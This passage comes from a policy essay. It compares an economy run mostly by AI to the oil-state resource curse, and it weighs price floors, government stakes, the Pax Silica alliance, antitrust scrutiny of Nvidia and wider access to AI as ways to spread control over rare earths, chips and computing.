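Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect had appeared only around 1980. Before the nationalisations of the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit, so a country could export a lot of oil without its ruler getting rich. This explanation fits the theory well, but Andersen and Ross proposed it after seeing the longer data, so it is less convincing than a prediction would have been. If they are right, nationalising an industry protects a country from a powerful company but can also free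 its ruler from depending on taxpayers.

Rulers with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats ruled both. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences largely to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion in the 1970s, which gave him good reason to win people over with schools and clinics.

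In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI and robots produce most of the income, governments and companies will have little financial reason to invest in people's education, health or wages. They expect this effect to be stronger than in states that depend on oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run the ministries and the army. AI could do those jobs and also detect and put down revolts, so rulers might not need to provide services such as clinics to prevent unrest.

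Control of materials and factories determines who gets the income from them. If a few mines, chip plants and robot factories produce most of a country's wealth, a ruler who controls them can pay for everything else. If a private company owns them and pays most of the taxes, the government may depend on that company rather than on its own citizens. Either way, ordinary people lose bargaining power. They would keep more of it if some human work stayed essential, as Jones and Tonetti expect, or if they owned shares in the automated industries.

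The analogy with oil is weak in one respect, because oil money mostly reached governments that were already autocratic or had weak institutions, whereas the countries now closest to advanced AI include several old democracies. Voters there could tax the new wealth before they lost their influence. Norway did this with oil, saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after large oil discoveries, but those that had been strong democracies largely avoided this decline.

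After Norway found oil in 1969, it still needed its citizens as workers and taxpayers, and it had decades to decide what to do with the money. If industrial output doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold between elections four years apart, so voters might have only one or two chances to claim a share while the government still needed them.

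## Measures that spread control over inputs and capacity

Governments and voters have the best chance of limiting a supplier or company before it becomes indispensable. They can pay for alternative suppliers, restrict what dominant firms do, or maintain enough mutual dependence that cutting off supply would also hurt whoever did it. These measures can also give power to someone else, often a government.

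### Paying for a second supplier

A subsidy can pay for a refinery, but if the dominant supplier then sells more, the price falls and the new producer may go bankrupt, as Molycorp did in 2015. The Pentagon gave grant support to Jervois's cobalt mine in Idaho, but the company still suspended operations there when prices fell (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025, *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*).

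A price floor protects a producer against a fall in market prices. MP Materials now runs Molycorp's old mine in California. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare earth ingredient of strong magnets. If the market price is lower, the Pentagon pays the difference, even on material that MP stores or uses itself. In 2024 MP received $51 a kilogram.

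The Pentagon also agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials for a potential 15% stake, lend it $150 million for separating heavy rare earths, and ensure buyers for all of a new magnet factory's output for ten years, according to MP Materials (2025). In return, the Pentagon gets a share of MP's profits above a certain level. Banks committed another $1 billion to the factory, and Apple put $500 million into an existing MP plant.

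The cost of the guarantee depends on the market price. The table shows what the Pentagon would pay in a year on all of MP's NdPr.

| Market price per kilogram | At the 2026 rate of output (about 4,000 tonnes) | At planned output (about 6,500 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $40 million | $65 million |
| $60 | $200 million | $325 million |
| $40 | $280 million | $455 million |

MP recorded $8.1 million of income from the price floor in the third quarter of 2026, or about $8 a kilogram (MP Materials, 2026). Even the highest figure in the table is small compared with the $18 billion the Pentagon has requested for its stockpile. The floor also makes it harder for Chinese refiners to bankrupt MP, since they would have to accept low prices on far more metal than MP sells. But cheap metal would help Chinese magnet makers, so China as a whole would lose less than its refiners.

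MP produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr that quarter, 41% more than a year earlier. A year's output at that rate would meet about 7% of the demand for magnet rare earths that the IEA expects outside China in 2035. MP's magnets have passed General Motors' tests, and sales were due to begin in the fourth quarter. The new Texas factory is due to start commissioning in late 2028, according to finanzen.at's *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (2026). It would bring MP's capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, compared with the more than 16,000 tonnes the United States needed in 2020.

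Dysprosium is a bigger problem. Kannan and colleagues estimate that MP's mine could yield less than 20 tonnes a year even after expansion, while 10,000 tonnes of magnets can require 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. MP plans to fill the gap by processing other companies' ore and recycling old magnets. For now, the guarantee supports NdPr but does little for dysprosium and terbium, even though China's April 2025 licensing rules cover those two elements and not NdPr.

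A guarantee for one company also makes it harder for others to enter the market. A new American refiner would have to sell at the market price while MP received $110. In February 2026 Vice President JD Vance proposed that allied countries support prices together and enforce them with tariffs. By June the G7 countries were arguing about who would pay the higher prices and how to run the scheme, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces sceptical G7, divided industry* (2026). Each country has a reason to let the others pay, because its carmakers could buy cheap Chinese metal in normal times and turn to the subsidised mines in a crisis.

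### The state as shareholder

By October 2026 the second Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. At least 16 were with companies in metals, minerals and other natural resources. Tom Moerenhout of Columbia University told The National (*Where does Trump's critical minerals strategy go from here?*, 2026) that of roughly $30 billion in projects announced under the wider minerals programme, only $8 billion worth had started paying out.

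The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shareholder State* (2026) argues for government shareholdings because a young mining or magnet company may be unable to carry more debt, and because taxpayers who take the risk should share the gains. It also warns that the US government is buying stakes before it has settled how to value, manage or eventually sell them.

Some deals give the government control as well as a share of the profits. In September 2026 the Pentagon committed $450 million to Elmet, which makes tungsten and molybdenum products for missiles and submarines. According to *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, from the free-market Cato Institute, the Pentagon can appoint a director, veto a change of control and reserve all the output of the plants it funds for defence, without declaring an emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government put defence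 orders ahead of others, but it doesn't give the Pentagon a say in who owns or runs a company. Cato calls the deal closer to "quasi-nationalization" than to the usual minority stake, which seems fair for the plants but not for the whole company.

Officials who choose which companies to support can also favour their friends. USA Rare Earth got a $1.6 billion deal from the Commerce Department and raised private money through Cantor Fitzgerald, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run and his son now runs. Democrats in Congress have questioned whether this and other deals involved conflicts of interest. Even without favouritism, a company that relies on one department for its loans, prices and customers can't easily refuse its requests.

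### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from mines to data centres, among friendly countries. Seven countries signed its founding declaration, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026 (Kertai, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). On 15 November, ten of the members signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and agreed to set up working groups (Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The ten include Japan and South Korea but not the European Union, Taiwan (home to TSMC) or the Netherlands (home to ASML).

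The alliance's investment fund aims to raise $4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware, but the US government plans to contribute only $250 million, about 0.006% of that. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the State Department had spent.

The most concrete project is a planned industrial hub in the Philippines. The companies involved have yet to finalise their partnerships, according to ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against the plan, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026). None of these accounts describes a working refinery or factory resulting from Pax Silica. It has produced declarations and helped lead to bilateral agreements, such as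 the minerals framework that the United States signed with Qatar on 23 November (The National, *US deepens Gulf partnerships with Qatar critical minerals framework*, 2026).

An alliance could still help new suppliers at little expense by promising them customers. A magnet factory in Texas is a safer investment if Japanese and Korean companies will buy from it even when Chinese magnets are cheaper. Pax Silica's members have not made that promise. A commentary from the think tank CEPA calls the alliance's commitments vague and its criteria for joining unclear.

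### Limits on dominant firms

Merger control can stop a company from buying a chokepoint. In 2022 Nvidia dropped its planned $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose designs are in most phone processors, after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. Nvidia now wants to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models, for $12.93 billion. The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control over how AI reaches developers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

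The department is also looking into how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. Investigators have explored whether it offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. During a shortage, a seller could exclude rivals this way without an exclusive contract, because customers might buy its other products to avoid a small allocation. Stopping the practice would not produce more AI chips, but it would make it harder for Nvidia to extend its dominance to other equipment.

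Companies can sometimes avoid merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive instead of buying the company, and such deals often escape the automatic checks that apply to mergers. If the Justice Department finds fault with the deal, it will probably fine Nvidia rather than undo it, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. Nvidia is worth $5.4 trillion, so a fine would have to be very large to deter it.

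The Legal 500's *Semiconductor Antitrust* (2026) lists exclusive terms and coordinated capacity cuts among the practices that can create antitrust problems for chip companies. In 2005 the memory makers Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to pay a combined $485 million in fines.

The reported inquiries into Nvidia don't cover the five-year memory contracts that AI companies have signed. If regulators worried about hoarding, they could borrow a rule from crowded airports, where an airline usually has to use at least 80% of its take-off and landing slots or lose them. Under a similar rule, an AI company that reserved memory and left it in a warehouse would have to release some to other buyers. Contracts that pay for new factories could continue as long as the buyer used what it bought.

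Disclosure would make such a rule easier to enforce. The London Metal Exchange publishes data on how concentrated ownership of the metal in its warehouses is, and it requires anyone who holds half or more of a metal there to be ready to lend some of it at a capped rate. A similar register of AI chips and reserved factory output could give early warning of an attempt to corner the market. But a public register would show rivals how long a company could survive if its supplies were cut off. Even if the register were confidential, the government would have a list of assets it could seize.

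Competition cases are slow, and the government may not be neutral. The wider Nvidia investigation began under President Biden, and several generations of chips could become obsolete before it ends. The US government owns about a tenth of Intel, which wants to sell more AI chips, so a ruling against Nvidia might raise the value of the government's shares.

### Whether to keep some dependence

Reducing dependence also reduces a government's reasons to avoid conflict. In the earlier example of two rivals who dispute something worth 100, the one about to fall behind preferred to fight at once, because fighting was worth 40 to it and the stronger side would later concede at most 36. If war would also end trade worth 10 to each of them, fighting at once is worth only 30. The stronger side, which now has more to lose, would later concede up to 46, so the weaker side does better by waiting.

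If only the stronger side becomes self-sufficient, it again concedes no more than 36. The weaker side still prefers peace to fighting, but gets worse terms. If both become self-sufficient, the situation is the same as in the original example, and the weaker side fights.

China's behaviour is the strongest evidence on the other side. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China has been willing to restrict exports for political ends since its 2010 dispute with Japan, and that it can also push prices down until competitors fail and then tighten supply. When India joined Pax Silica, Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, said "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to Deccan Herald's *Pax Silica Alliance*. A country that could lose its car industry within weeks may give in long before the country restricting supply is harmed.

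Trade has also failed to prevent wars. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, a year before they went to war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade's effect on the risk of war depends on whether a state expects the trade to continue. A state that expects to lose vital supplies may attack while it still can, as Japan did in 1941. If Copeland is right, a government that wants to depend less on a rival should be careful about how quickly it reduces the rival's dependence on their trade.

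There is a good case for partial self-sufficiency. In the earlier magnet example, an industry that lost 30% of its supply would lose about 11% of its output, compared with about 75% if it lost 80%. A country that made 70% of its own magnets could therefore survive a cut-off of imports but would still want to avoid one. Reaching 70% would also cost less than reaching 100% and would leave some trade to protect.

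However, a government can't force a rival to depend on it. China, for example, has let in only a small share of the H200 chips that the United States was willing to sell it.

### Wider access to computing and AI

A handful of American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Hadshar suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that more governments and companies can run advanced AI. Hadshar also suggests sharing the best models widely where that is safe. Where it isn't, developers could give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that nobody has far better AI than everyone else.

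A country's independence in AI depends on what it controls. If it uses a model on a foreign company's servers, the company can cut it off. If it has its own data centre, it can keep running the models it has, but the American rules of November 2026 can restrict whom it serves using advanced chips it has already installed. It is safest from a cut-off if it also holds a copy of the model, which nobody can take back remotely.

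That is also the riskiest kind of sharing. Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each organisation with a copy has a 1% chance a year of leaking or misusing it. The yearly risk is 1% with one holder and about 18% with 20 independent holders. Hadshar takes this objection seriously and adds that a sole developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety to beat competitors. But the struggle to become the sole developer could be dangerous too, and with good enough safeguards, wider sharing would also help people defend themselves.

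How widely AI should be shared probably depends on its use. Many countries could use AI that designs magnets without dysprosium or helps run a refinery, with little danger to anyone else. A general model that can do this work might also be capable in biology, so its developer would have to block dangerous requests. Blocking them effectively usually requires keeping the model on servers the developer controls, which means the countries using it could lose access.

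### How a remedy can create a new monopoly

An alliance that ends a rival's monopoly may gain leverage of its own. In the earlier bargaining example, the supplier went from gaining 50 to giving up 130 once its customers had a good substitute and could still retaliate. If Pax Silica's members built enough refineries and magnet plants while China still couldn't make EUV machines, China would be in that supplier's position. Davidson estimates that the United States and its allies are also large enough, if they act together, to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it.

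The smaller members would then have to worry about the largest one, especially if they relied on it for AI. They have had little public debate about this. The European Parliament did not debate the EU's membership of Pax Silica before member states' ambassadors authorised it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026).

Careful design can limit the power that a remedy creates. A government can hold non-voting shares and commit to selling them by a certain date. It can offer a price floor to every producer who meets the same standard. An alliance can spread its refineries over several countries so that no single government could close them all, although several small refineries would cost more to run than one large one.

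Private buyers can also insist on a second supplier. In the early 1980s IBM did not want to rely on Intel alone for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel licensed its design to a smaller company, AMD. AMD later became Intel's main competitor in processors and is now one of the few companies challenging Nvidia in AI chips.
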